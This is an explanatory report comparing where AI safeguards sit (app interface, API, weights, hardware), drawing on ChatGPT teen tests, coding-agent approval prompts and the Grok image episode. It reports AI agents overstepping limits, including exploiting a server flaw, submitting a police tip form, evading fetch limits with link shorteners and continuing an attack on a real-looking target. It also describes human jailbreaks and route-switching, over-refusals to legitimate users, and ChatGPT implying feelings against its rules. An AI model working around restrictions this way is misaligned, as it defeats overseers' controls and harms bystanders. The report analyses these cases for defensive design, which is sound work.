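More alerts would not always make teenagers safer. One of the teenagers in the test scenarios lives with an abusive father, and an alert to him could put her in more danger. An app can identify the adult linked to an account, but it may have no information about whether that adult is safe to alert. Frequent false alarms might also lead parents to ignore alerts, or teenagers to stop confiding in the app or unlink their accounts.

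### Crisis referrals

A crisis referral gives a person in danger a helpline number or another way to reach human help. It works only if the system recognises the crisis and the person acts on the referral. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of the watchdog's 390 mental-health prompts needed a referral.

| What ChatGPT's answer included | Before the launch | After the launch |
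|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| A specific medical or mental-health professional | 68% | 58% |
| Any hotline, professional or general medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouragement to involve a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| A crisis hotline, on suicide and self-harm prompts only | 88% | 77% |

The fall from 77 to 74 per cent is only about six prompts and could be chance. Hotline referrals fell more overall, but the change varied by subject. They dropped from 63 to 3 per cent on depression prompts and rose from 4 to 58 per cent on substance use prompts. The clinical reviewers also judged much of the advice after the launch to be sound, and in some areas better than before.

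ChatGPT also offered a crisis resource on 27 of 30 prompts about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, though the psychiatrists judged that none of the prompts needed one. A teenager who keeps seeing the same referral may have stopped reading it by the time they need it.

A model that writes helpline referrals into its answers may word them inconsistently or leave them out. An app could instead display a fixed helpline card whenever a classifier detects a crisis. This would guarantee the wording and keep the number visible, although the classifier could still miss a crisis.

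The interface can also make a crisis conversation worse. During a test conversation about hearing voices after four days without sleep, ChatGPT prompted the user to choose which of two answers they preferred. During another test conversation, about disordered eating, it prompted the user for an app store rating after an hour. An app needs to pass a crisis signal to its other features as well as to the model, so that those features don't interrupt the conversation.

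### Break reminders and statements that ChatGPT is AI

Break reminders are meant to interrupt very long use. In nearly 2,000 prompts after the launch, testers saw two reminders, both in single chats of more than 150 messages. They saw none in three-hour sessions of almost 400 prompts spread over several chats. The reminders seem to depend on the length of a single chat rather than the total time spent in the app. The app could easily measure that time, so this is a design flaw rather than a limit of interfaces.

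To learn whether reminders work, and not just how many appear, researchers would need to show them to a random half of users and compare how long each half kept chatting and how they slept or felt afterwards. OpenAI published no such comparison with its announcement, and the watchdog's test did not measure whether reminders work.

Some companion chatbot laws require a statement that the user is talking to a machine. These statements correct the belief that the chatbot is a person, and can stop a scammer or a careless company from passing it off as one. They do less for a teenager who knows that ChatGPT is software and feels attached to it anyway.

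The model's words can also weaken the notice. OpenAI's rules for users under 18 forbid ChatGPT to imply that it has feelings, but when testers asked for its favourite colour, it answered "Probably deep blue" with a blue heart. When a tester said that friends were worried about how much they talked to ChatGPT, it told them they didn't have to stop. The watchdog tried 168 such prompts on accounts for a 13-year-old and a 17-year-old, and most answers were effectively the same as before the launch. A label at the edge of the screen is unlikely to counteract an hour of conversation with a model that talks like a friend, so this safeguard depends mainly on training the model.

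### Limits on features and information

An interface's strongest safeguard is to leave a feature out. A child can't misuse an image generator that isn't in the app, and no classifier has to judge each request. The protection ends when the child finds another way to reach the same feature. Restrictions on the Grok chatbot's image tools had the same weakness. Leaving a feature out also blocks every legitimate use of it.

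Some of ChatGPT's limits work only as suggestions. The new homework reminder appeared in 91 per cent of test runs with the tutoring mode off, but ChatGPT still completed all 80 assignments, whereas before the launch it had completed about 80 per cent of assignments. Parents can also set Study Hours, during which new chats start in the tutoring mode, but a teenager can leave the mode in seconds without opening any settings. In the test, ChatGPT then completed every assignment. Quiet Hours, which shut the app completely, were harder to avoid, but testers got past them too.

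Both schedules rely partly on something the teenager controls, so the interface is a poor place to enforce them, though it is the right place for the parent to set them. OpenAI stores the schedule and runs the servers, so it could enforce the parent's choice on the servers instead.

The firmest limit in the test was on explicit romantic or sexual roleplay, which ChatGPT refused every time, before and after the launch. It was less consistent about violence, and in one case said it would not play a scene and then began it in the next sentence.

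On 30 October, OpenAI announced further limits on violence and weapons and said it would begin rolling them out within weeks. Only some of the limits depend on age.

| Measure | Who it applies to |
|---|---|
| Less practical information about weapons and security systems, even when the chat seems harmless | Users whom OpenAI treats as under 18 |
| Less detail about past mass attacks and the people who carried them out | Everyone |
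| More cautious answers when recent chats show warning signs of violence | Everyone |
| The same caution without any warning signs | Users predicted to be under 18, once OpenAI has it working |
| Automatic ending of chats in which someone seems fixated on violence, and possible account pauses if this happens repeatedly | Everyone |
| A message to a linked parent when OpenAI pauses a teenager's account | Linked teenagers, once OpenAI has it working |

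OpenAI says ChatGPT's limits concerning past mass attacks apply "regardless of a user's age or reason for asking" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks*). Older rules already prohibited help with planning violence and restricted help that could let teenagers obtain weapons (EconoTimes, 2026, *OpenAI Tightens ChatGPT Weapons Rules for Teens and Adds Violence Safeguards*).

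The limits for teenagers can be stricter because they don't apply to adults, but they are only as reliable as OpenAI's age estimates. If the system treats a 13-year-old as 19, as it did in the watchdog's test, the child gets the same answer about weapons as an adult. Rules that apply to everyone don't depend on age estimates, but they also give a historian researching a massacre less detail, even when the information is available elsewhere online.

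### Approval prompts before an agent acts

Approval prompts are meant to stop an AI agent from doing something harmful or unwanted. Before the agent runs a command or deletes a file, for example, it asks the user to allow or reject the action. In principle, these prompts are the best case for the end-to-end argument, since only the user knows whether they want the file deleted.

Most of the evidence on whether people read these prompts comes from coding agents. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. That rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, because if one command in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 per cent.

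In a more informative experiment from the same article, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company for a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, rejected it. Testers caught about 17 per cent of such commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

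Anthropic gave the same commands to an automated classifier, which blocked 937 of them (89.0 per cent). The testers caught only six of the 116 that the classifier missed, so using both checks would have raised the share caught to 89.6 per cent.

Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing most approval prompts with its own classifier. The testers were also not working on their own code, and people may take more care when their own files are at risk. But surveys and incident reports support the same conclusion. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers about their real work. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61 per cent still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems did so more often than those who didn't, so knowing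 about the risk doesn't seem to be enough to make people review actions closely. The sample was not representative, and people may have described their habits inaccurately.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of the reports, users had allowed actions automatically, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt did not make the effect clear. For example, it might show a short, routine-looking command that ran a script whose contents the user couldn't see.

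*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that frequent approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to finish rather than growing trust. Software designed to treat each click as a sign of trust may then ask for permission less and less often.

People seem to object when they have something meaningful to judge. Claude Code users rejected 39 per cent of the plans it presented for approval, compared with 3 per cent of individual actions. Users probably rejected many of the plans over quality rather than safety, but the rejections suggest that they were reading the plans. However, one approval at the start can't cover everything an agent does later, especially if the agent encounters a web page with hidden instructions meant to redirect it.

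*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares several designs for approving an agent's actions. A bare "Allow this action?" gives the user too little information to decide, while an "always allow" button reduces fatigue but gradually widens what the agent can do. According to the paper, only screening actions by risk, so that people see fewer prompts, offers both low fatigue and high security, but in May the study found no product that used this approach.

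In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier checks each action and blocks risky ones. The agent then looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the user has to approve actions manually again. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans.

Auto mode is still an interface safeguard, because another company's coding agent built on the same model would not have it. The experiment therefore compares two checks that one product could use, and doesn't show that infrastructure protects people better than an interface does. The automated check was much better at spotting danger, but a classifier can't consent on a user's behalf. It might correctly classify deleting a folder of old photographs as something that wouldn't damage the computer, even though the owner wanted to keep them.

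## Which layer is harder to get around?

In January 2026, Elon Musk's AI company xAI and its social network X restricted the image tools of the chatbot Grok on one access route at a time, so people who wanted to undress somebody in a photo could keep using the other routes. A safeguard in the shared model or its API would have been harder to get around, because switching to another button or app doesn't remove it. This is usually true, but it depends on who is trying. Someone with a copy of the weights can avoid the API's safeguards completely, and AI agents sometimes work around restrictions without being asked to.

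### Grok in January 2026

People could reach Grok's image tools in at least four ways. On X, they could click an "Edit image" button on a picture, or tag Grok's account in a reply and Grok would post the resulting picture publicly. They could also use Grok's own website or its app.

According to The Independent, on 29 December 2025 X users got a feature for altering photos of real people, and many asked Grok to undress women and children. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from 31 December, up from 311,762 in the nine days before.

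Genevieve Oh, who researches deepfakes (realistic fake images of people), examined what Grok's account posted over 24 hours in early January and found about 6,700 sexualised or undressing images an hour. Nolan (2026), in *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok's AI image generation*, reports that these made up 85 per cent of Grok's images and that the five other leading sites for sexualised deepfakes averaged 79 an hour. Oh's figures imply about 7,900 images of all kinds an hour, whereas 4.4 million images in nine days is about 20,000 an hour. She may have measured a quieter day or missed some posts.

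The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, took a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok made between 29 December and 8 January. It classified 12,995 as sexualised in an AI-assisted analysis, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. It also found 101 sexualised images of children. Scaled up to all 4.6 million, those counts give about 3 million sexualised images, including about 23,000 of children. Random sampling error could put the larger estimate off by about 1 per cent and the estimate for children off by a fifth, because the latter is based on only 101 images.

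The definition of "sexualised" matters more than the sampling error. The Center counted anyone in underwear or swimwear, and Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* notes that the Center did not look at the original photos or determine whether people had consented. Conger and colleagues used a narrower test and reached a lower estimate. They had two AI models search 525,000 images for sexual pictures of women, checked a selection by hand, and estimated that at least 41 per cent of Grok's posts, or 1.8 million images, contained them.

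The first restriction came overnight between 8 and 9 January, when Grok's account began telling people who didn't pay for X that image generation and editing were "currently limited to paying subscribers". Ars Technica's *X's half-assed attempt to paywall Grok doesn't block free image editing* confirmed that people without a subscription could still edit pictures on X, and Hadas Gold of CNN reported that Grok's website and app still made images for free. Many news outlets wrongly took the message to mean that X had closed the tools to everyone but subscribers.

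On 14 January, X announced that Grok's account would no longer edit photos to show real people in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. It also promised to block such images on X where they are illegal. Matthews (2026) reported in The Washington Times that the next day free users could still edit pictures with the button. Paul Bouchaud of AI Forensics, a nonprofit that investigates online platforms, uploaded a photo to Grok's website and had Grok put the person in a bikini.

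| Way to reach Grok's image tools | After 9 January | After 14 January |
|---|---|---|
| Tagging Grok in a reply on X | Paying subscribers only | Paying subscribers only, with no edits putting real people in revealing clothing |
| "Edit image" button on X | Free | Still worked for free users on 15 January |
| Grok's website | Free | Still put a real person in a bikini |
| Grok's app | Free | Still made sexual images in private on 22 January |

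### What the first restriction achieved

Conger and colleagues report that the limit of 9 January still significantly reduced the number of images. Public posting causes much of the harm, because classmates, colleagues and strangers can see the picture and pass it on. TechSpot suggests that X wanted a quick way to keep controversial edits out of the public feed, and a limit on public replies suits that aim. A user could still make a picture privately and post it by hand, but that takes an extra step.

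The evidence doesn't show how many people switched to another route. Conger and colleagues used figures from a company that collects posts on X, so the figures leave out pictures that people made in the app and kept or sent privately. Total production may have fallen much less than public posting did.

The payment requirement was a weak barrier even where it applied. X has subscribers' payment details, which could help the police identify an offender. But Henry Ajder, a deepfakes expert quoted by Nolan, said that people can give false information or use temporary payment methods, and that identification comes only after the damage is done. Ashley St. Clair, one of the people users had targeted, said many of the accounts responsible were already verified.

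### What a shared safeguard would have changed

xAI made the model behind all four routes, so it could have checked every finished picture before sending it to any of them. One classifier at that point would have covered the public replies, the edit button, the website and the app. Bouchaud said Grok's website could produce nudity that Grok on X would not, which suggests that at least some of the filters belonged to individual products.

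The classifier could have compared the uploaded photo with the edited one and blocked the result if clothing had disappeared, without identifying the person in it. But it couldn't have determined whether the person had agreed to the edit, so it would also have stopped a swimwear shop from using the tool on pictures of its own models.

A shared safeguard would also have had gaps. After 14 January, Grok's account mostly ignored requests to dress women in bikinis but still made pictures of them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. If xAI had put the same rule in a shared classifier, that gap would have existed on all four routes, but xAI could have closed it everywhere with one correction.

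X later added another safeguard, which Engadget describes in *You can (sort of) block Grok from editing your uploaded photos*. People who upload a picture can stop others from tagging Grok in a reply to request an edit of it, but the setting doesn't block other ways of editing the picture.

### Safeguards in a row

When a request has to pass two safeguards, the share that gets through both is:

share let through = share missed by safeguard A × share of those also missed by safeguard B

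Suppose an app's filter and the API owner's classifier each miss 10 per cent of harmful requests. If their failures are independent, 1 per cent of harmful requests get past both (10% × 10%). But requests that get past the filter may be unusually well disguised. If the classifier misses 60 per cent of those requests, 6 per cent get past both (10% × 60%).

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2026) applies the same reasoning to methods for making AI systems behave as intended. Using several protections in case one fails is known as defence in depth. If all the methods failed in exactly the same situations, using more of them would add no protection, so the paper examines how far seven such methods share seven ways of failing.

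In Anthropic's test of approval prompts for coding agents, the automated classifier missed 11 per cent of the dangerous commands and the human testers missed 86 per cent. If the two had failed independently, 9.5 per cent would have got past both. The actual figure was 10.4 per cent, because the testers missed 95 per cent of the commands that the classifier had missed. Those commands seem to have been harder for people to catch too.

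An app maker's filter is less likely to fail in the same cases as the API owner's classifier if it uses information the owner lacks, such as the user's age or previous warnings.

These figures describe a single attempt, and many people will try again. If each attempt has the same chance *p* of getting through, and one result doesn't affect the next, then over *n* attempts:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

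If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, a person who tries 100 times has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. If the API's owner closes the account after five blocked requests, the chance falls to about 5 per cent. These figures assume that attempts are independent, but real attempts are not, because sending the same text twice usually gets the same result and a skilled attacker learns from each failure. The calculation still shows why monitoring accounts can add more protection than a slightly better classifier.

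### Several routes to the same result

Adding a safeguard to one access route does nothing for the others. The overall success rate depends on how many people use each route:

overall success = sum of (share using each route × share that gets through on it)

Suppose 90 per cent of casual attempts use a route that lets through 1 per cent of them, and the other 10 per cent use an unguarded route. Overall, 10.9 per cent of attempts succeed (0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 100%). A determined person will look for the unguarded route and always succeed.

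| Situation | Casual attempts that succeed | Determined person |
|---|---|---|
| One guarded and one unguarded route | 10.9% | Always succeeds |
| The guarded route becomes ten times stricter | 10.1% | Always succeeds |
| Half the people on the unguarded route move to the guarded one | 6.0% | Always succeeds |
| One in five people blocked on the guarded route tries the unguarded one | 28.7% | Always succeeds |
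| Both routes get the same safeguard | 1% | Succeeds in 1% of attempts |

Making a good safeguard stricter hardly matters while another route has none. The number of people who use the unguarded route matters more, especially the number who switch to it after a refusal. These rates are invented, but a company could measure its own by checking how often people it blocks in one of its products soon appear in another.

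The Grok figures suggest that convenience strongly affects which route people take. Undressing sites already existed, but Grok's account made about 85 times as many such images an hour as the sites' average of 79. Even if that average was for each site, the five together made fewer than 400 an hour. Many of the people who asked Grok for such pictures had probably never looked for a specialist site. Restricting the most convenient route can prevent harm by these people, even though determined people still have alternatives.

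An unguarded model is also useful only if it can do what the person wants. A mediocre image model can make a humiliating fake picture, so an old downloaded copy is enough. Somebody who needs expert scientific help may get much less from an open-weight model that lags behind the best closed ones. A well-guarded API is therefore more valuable against harms that require the most capable models than against those that almost any model can cause.

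### How each layer holds up against different people

The table compares safeguards at their best, and many companies' safeguards are much weaker.

| Who is trying | Interface | API | Weights | Chips and cloud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual user | Weak, because they can switch apps or change a setting | Strong | Moderate | No effect on single requests |
| Skilled user | Very weak | Hours of work, with a risk of losing the account | Weak without other safeguards | No effect on single requests |
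| Business customer | Absent unless the business builds its own | Strong, and the owner can close the account | Moderate, but weaker if the owner allows fine-tuning | Relevant only if the business rents many chips |
| Holder of the weights | Absent | Absent | Refusals last minutes, and missing knowledge is cheap to restore | Limit large-scale use only |
| AI agent | Labels do nothing and approval prompts do little, but cutting off tools works well | Strong against plainly dangerous actions, weaker when each step looks routine | Moderate | Little effect |

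A casual user typically tries another app or copies a jailbreak from the internet. Switching apps gets around safeguards in the interface, and many jailbreaks get past a model's trained refusals. But in Anthropic's automated tests, API classifiers stopped most of those jailbreaks.

How well safeguards hold up against skilled users can depend more on the company than on the layer. In the tests run with FAR.AI, known techniques produced universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 but none for the Anthropic and OpenAI models. Moving Grok's image restrictions to the API would have applied the same restrictions on every route, but their effectiveness would still have depended on the quality of the shared classifier.

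A skilled user can also bypass every safeguard in the developer's own app by opening an API account as a business customer. The developer therefore shouldn't count on its app to make up for a weakness in its API. Allowing fine-tuning adds another risk, because customers can use it to weaken the model's refusals.

The ranking changes for someone who has the model's weights. API classifiers are among the best defences against everyone else, but a downloaded copy doesn't include them. Only the safeguards built into the weights remain, and filtering the training data gives longer-lasting protection than training the model to refuse.

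### Agents that work around restrictions

An AI agent can get around a safeguard without meaning any harm, because the safeguard keeps it from finishing its task. It can try one alternative after another in seconds, so its chance of finding a way around is closer to a determined person's than to a casual user's.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes four kinds of unintended action by its Claude models on real websites and servers. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form when it should not have, and reached data that should have required an access token or payment. It also used link-shortening services to get around limits in its tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic said the known cases had minimal real-world impact and that it had notified every government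 agency involved.

Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July, Anthropic had the model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On a website about unsolved murders, Claude filled in a sensitive form belonging to the Philadelphia police as if it might have information about a case. The police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic told them in October. They then found that it had gone into the website's spam and that nobody had forwarded it to investigators.

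Anthropic calls most of this behaviour "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task as given. Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that Anthropic's report doesn't give the number of incidents found or records searched. The cases therefore show that agents sometimes work around restrictions, but not how often.

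Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than the incidents it had reported in July and September, when Claude models went too far during cybersecurity exercises. Its September assessment found that the models stayed focused on the exercises, never tried to hide evidence and sometimes tried to stop. But when researchers replayed one incident with an edited record that gave stronger signs that the target was real, Claude Mythos 5 went on attacking it. A safeguard that relies on the agent to notice that a target is real may therefore fail even when the agent has good evidence that it is.

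After the October findings, Anthropic switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that new monitoring tools reliably catch this behaviour. This stops an agent from reaching any real website, but only in Anthropic's own tests, and Anthropic gives up tests in which it had deliberately let Claude use the internet to measure its performance on real tasks. The company says it is also changing Claude's training, which would affect the model wherever it is used, including in customers' products, but would only make such behaviour less likely.

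A sandbox also has to be set up correctly. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that a review of recent tests found no case of a model breaking out of a properly working sandbox to reach outside resources it wasn't supposed to. The review also found several configuration mistakes that models had used, although none led to a compromise of outside systems.

Anthropic also added a classifier that detects attempts to probe or escape a test environment. It blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Ending the task matters because a persistent agent may look for another way if it can continue after a refusal. If each attempt had a 1 per cent chance of success, 50 independent attempts would give the agent a 39 per cent chance of getting through at least once. Rijo reports that Anthropic's new tools blocked every case described in the October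 report. That is encouraging, but the company already knew about those cases, and agents may find workarounds that nobody has tested.

### Blunt safeguards and slow repairs

Critics of deep safeguards can object that they are blunt and slow to fix. Unlike a rule in one app, which affects only that app's users, a rule in the shared model affects a swimwear shop, a medical illustrator and a harasser alike. If the rule is wrong, they all have to wait for the model's owner to change it.

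Shared safeguards are blunt, though an API's owner can make them less so. The owner can relax a classifier for verified customers or apply a stricter one to users an app has labelled as children, but can do neither with a downloaded model. The owner can also reserve the strictest shared rules for things that almost no honest customer needs. Sexualised pictures of children are the clearest example, since no app or purpose would justify an exception. Edited pictures of adults in swimwear are much harder to write a rule for, because whether they cause harm depends on consent, and only the people involved know whether it was given.

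Deeper safeguards take longer to repair. An API's owner can update a classifier for every customer at once. Changing a model's trained behaviour requires more training and testing, and a developer can't correct copies that people have already downloaded. A flaw in a chip may last as long as the chip is in use. The objection is therefore strong for weights and hardware but weak for API safeguards, which cover almost as many routes as trained refusals.

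Interface safeguards aren't necessarily quicker to repair when a company has several interfaces. X changed its rules on 9 and 14 January, but the app and website still made sexual images more than a week after the second change. Each change may have been quick, but the company needed a separate one for each interface.

A shared safeguard has another weakness, which is that one flaw exposes every app at the same time. Suppose 20 apps use the same model, and in any month there is a 5 per cent chance that somebody publishes a jailbreak that works on a given filter. If all the apps share one filter, there is a 5 per cent chance that all 20 are open. If each has its own equally good filter and the failures are independent, the chance that at least one is open is:

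1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64 per cent

Separate filters are much worse against a determined person, who needs only one app whose filter has failed. For a casual user who stays with one app, the risk is 5 per cent either way. Separate filters prevent a month in which every app fails together, which matters if the harm comes from very large numbers of people acting at once, as it did with Grok. An owner that relies on a shared filter therefore needs a quick way to detect and fix failures.

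Switching an ability off is often the fastest deep safeguard, and the bluntest. Engadget noted that xAI could have stopped all image generation until it had fixed the problem properly. That would have worked on every route at once, without needing a classifier to recognise a bikini or a leotard. It would also have taken the tool away from everyone who used it harmlessly, and xAI would have had to accept that loss itself. Anthropic accepted a similar loss when it cut its own tests off from the internet.

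## Who controls each layer, and what does that control cost others?

A few companies control most AI chips, cloud data centres and leading models, while many thousands of businesses control the apps. Those few companies can enforce safeguards, but also mistakenly block legitimate work, across a large part of the industry. The people affected often can't tell which company blocked them, or ask it to reconsider.

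### The companies at each layer

Nvidia's chips provide most of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. Nvidia designs the chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them. TSMC had 72.5% of the market for making chips to other companies' designs in the second quarter, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). That figure includes chips that aren't for AI.

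*Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports cloud market shares of 26 per cent for Amazon, 19 per cent for Microsoft and 16 per cent for Google. These figures also include ordinary services such as website hosting. Ownership of AI chips is more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 per cent of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024.

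The leading model developers do not yet use most of this compute, according to tentative estimates in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Their shares of model use are harder to measure, because counting users, requests or revenue gives different answers and nobody can count requests to downloaded models. Almost all phones use an operating system made by Apple or Google, which also run the main app stores outside China.

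| Party | What it can change alone | What it can see | Reason to add a safeguard | Reason not to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip designers and makers | Security features in the hardware, and whom they sell to | Buyers, and sometimes where the chips are | Keeping permission to export | Customers may buy elsewhere |
| Cloud companies | Who may rent chips, and how many | The paying customer, number of chips and hours of use | Avoiding penalties | Customers want privacy |
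| Model developers | Training, API classifiers and customer accounts | Requests and answers on their own servers | One repair protects every customer | False refusals drive customers to rivals |
| Businesses using an API | Features, warnings, system prompt and their own filters | The user's history, and often their age | Trust from parents, schools or employers | Cost, and less time spent in the app |
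| App stores and operating systems | Which apps they distribute, and device settings | The device account, but usually not the chats | Trust in the device | Disputes with app makers, and lost fees |
| Users | Their settings and choice of product | What they do with the answer | Protection for themselves or their children | Inconvenience |

One company can appear in several rows. Google designs chips, rents them out, develops models, makes apps and runs both an operating system and an app store. According to Epoch AI, it also held more AI compute than anyone else at the end of 2025, mainly in chips it had designed. Because Google works at all these layers, it could coordinate safeguards that would otherwise need agreement among five companies. A business that disagreed with Google's rules could still use another company's model, but it might need Google's app store to reach its customers.

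### Rules passed down by contract

Developers use contracts to restrict behaviour that their software can't detect. A usage policy lists what customers may not do with a model. A business that builds on an API typically has to accept the developer's policy and hold its own users to it. If a pupil uses the homework app to harass a classmate, the developer can take action against the homework company but has no contract with the pupil.

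A usage policy can also cover what happens after the answer leaves the API. For example, it can forbid a landlord from using a model's summaries to reject tenants because of their race. A classifier can't detect this use, so the developer depends on complaints, audits or the landlord's honesty to find out.

Some rules vary by customer. Google's Gemini API has let businesses loosen its filters for harassment and hate speech, but not its protections against child abuse material. Anthropic has given the US Defense Department looser terms than it gave its commercial customers. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), those terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. The department used Anthropic's model through the platforms of other companies, which had agreed to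 Anthropic's policy.

Adjustable settings let the business that knows its users decide what suits them. A writing tool for crime novelists has to describe violence more freely than a homework app. But a business can loosen a filter just to stop complaints, without replacing it with anything better suited to its users. A developer can reduce this risk by making the strict setting the default and asking businesses to explain why they need a looser one.

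### When each company relies on another

Suppose the homework company assumes the model's owner will handle questions about self-harm, because the owner advertises its classifiers. The owner assumes the homework company will label requests from children, so it applies its adult settings to unlabeled ones. A child then gets an answer meant for an adult, although either company could have prevented it. Testing the app or the API alone wouldn't reveal the mistake, because each works as designed, so someone has to test the finished product from a child's account.

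CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026) is meant to close such gaps. CoSAI, the Coalition for Secure AI, is a project of the standards body OASIS. The framework, approved in May, divides an AI system into five layers and describes eight roles, from data provider to end user. Its central rule is that each component should have exactly one accountable party.

CoSAI illustrates the problem with a customer service chatbot that leaks personal data after a prompt injection, an input that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. Typically, the model provider blames the configuration, the cloud provider points to its customer, and the app team blames the model. The framework gives each of them a specific duty instead:

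| Party | What it answers for |
|---|---|
| Model provider | The model's susceptibility to the attack, and documenting known weaknesses |
| Cloud or platform provider | Keeping customers' systems separate, so that the damage stays contained |
| App developer | Checking inputs and limiting what data the chatbot can reach |
| Organisation using the chatbot | Classifying its data, deciding what the chatbot may access and preparing for incidents |

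This division is useful because it assigns each fix to the party that can make it. CoSAI also mentions a customer who got a car dealer's chatbot to agree to sell a 2024 Chevrolet for $1. The model's developer couldn't have known the dealer's prices or who had authority to approve a sale, but the dealer could have prevented the problem by not letting the chatbot make binding offers.

The framework is less clear about filters. It assigns input checks and output filtering to app developers, and very similar checks to companies that run models. The overlap can provide a backup, but each company might treat the other's filter as the main one. A contract could prevent this by stating which harms each filter covers, who fixes a failure and how quickly.

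CoSAI's framework also isn't binding, and small customers have little power to negotiate. A large developer can offer the homework company standard terms that leave it with most of the duties, and the company can accept them or find another model. A company may also be assigned duties it lacks the means to carry out. A three-person business, for example, may be accountable for filtering outputs but have no one who can build a good filter.

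### Cloudflare, 8chan and Kiwi Farms

People had a similar argument about internet infrastructure before chatbots became popular. Cloudflare protects websites from traffic floods meant to knock them offline, and a controversial site may not stay up without this protection. In August 2019, Cloudflare dropped the forum 8chan after a gunman posted a manifesto there and killed 23 people in El Paso, Texas. Its chief executive, Matthew Prince, said the company was very uncomfortable deciding what could stay online.

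Three years later, campaigners asked Cloudflare to drop Kiwi Farms, a forum whose users organised harassment of individuals. On 31 August 2022, the company argued that security services should work more like a utility, comparing them to a phone company, which doesn't cut people off for saying awful things. It blocked Kiwi Farms three days later, citing an immediate threat to human life. By then, 8chan had returned under another name, and Kiwi Farms later came back with help from other providers.

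One of the best arguments against safeguards deep in the infrastructure is that once a company shows it can and will block something, governments and campaigners have a reason to demand more. Cloudflare said that after it dropped 8chan and, earlier, a neo-Nazi site, authoritarian governments increasingly asked it to stop protecting human rights organisations, often quoting the company's own reasoning. An AI developer with a classifier for weapons instructions could face similar pressure to add one for political criticism, and the technical change might be small.

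Another objection is that few users can challenge such a decision. If an API's owner blocks a pupil's question, the homework app may show only "Something went wrong". The pupil doesn't know which company blocked the question or where to complain, and the app's maker may not know the reason. The API's owner could partly solve this by telling the app's maker which rule caused the block and letting it appeal on the user's behalf. Detailed explanations would also help attackers test the classifier, so the message might name the broad subject but not the words that triggered the block.

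API safeguards can be more selective than Cloudflare is when it drops a website. A classifier can refuse one answer and leave the rest of the service working, whereas dropping a website removes everything on it, including harmless posts. But a dropped website can look for another security provider, while a biologist who needs one of the most capable models has only a few suppliers to choose from, and switching won't help if they all use similar rules.

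### The cost of proving a legitimate purpose

Security researchers now face a version of this problem, because developers increasingly limit help with attack techniques to verified users. Verification gives researchers more access than a ban for everyone would, but it involves paperwork, delay and the risk of being refused by a company, which they wouldn't face with an open model.

The paperwork is a much larger burden for people who work alone. If an application takes five hours, a bank that applies once for a security team of 200 spends 1.5 minutes per person, while a freelancer spends all five hours. A freelancer may also have no company registration or well-known employer to support the application. Students, hobbyists and researchers in poorer countries can have the same difficulty, although they find many software flaws.

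Verification can also discourage people with good reasons to stay anonymous, such as someone investigating spyware that a government uses against journalists. People who want to study weaknesses in the developer's own products would have to ask that developer for permission to use the best tool.

In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some legitimate requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The US District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic worked promptly with the government and other companies to give the agency suitable access. The CDC had the contacts to get this fixed, but a small hospital laboratory with the same problem might give up.

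Developers can reduce these burdens without opening the model to everyone. They could publish the criteria, set a deadline for decisions, let universities or professional bodies vouch for individuals, and have someone outside the original team hear appeals. Each option takes staff time and gives impostors another process to exploit. A developer that restricts a widely useful ability should still accept some of this extra work and risk, because otherwise legitimate users bear the whole burden.

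### Why app makers often do too little

The main reply to these objections is that leaving safeguards to app makers would produce too few of them. An app maker that looks only at its own finances will add a safeguard if:

cost of safeguard < chance of harm × size of loss × share of loss the app maker bears

Suppose an app has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing $1 million of harm, and a safeguard costing $3,000 a year would prevent it. The expected harm is $10,000 a year, so the safeguard is worthwhile for society. But if users and bystanders bear nine tenths of the loss, the app maker would spend $3,000 to avoid an expected loss of only $1,000.

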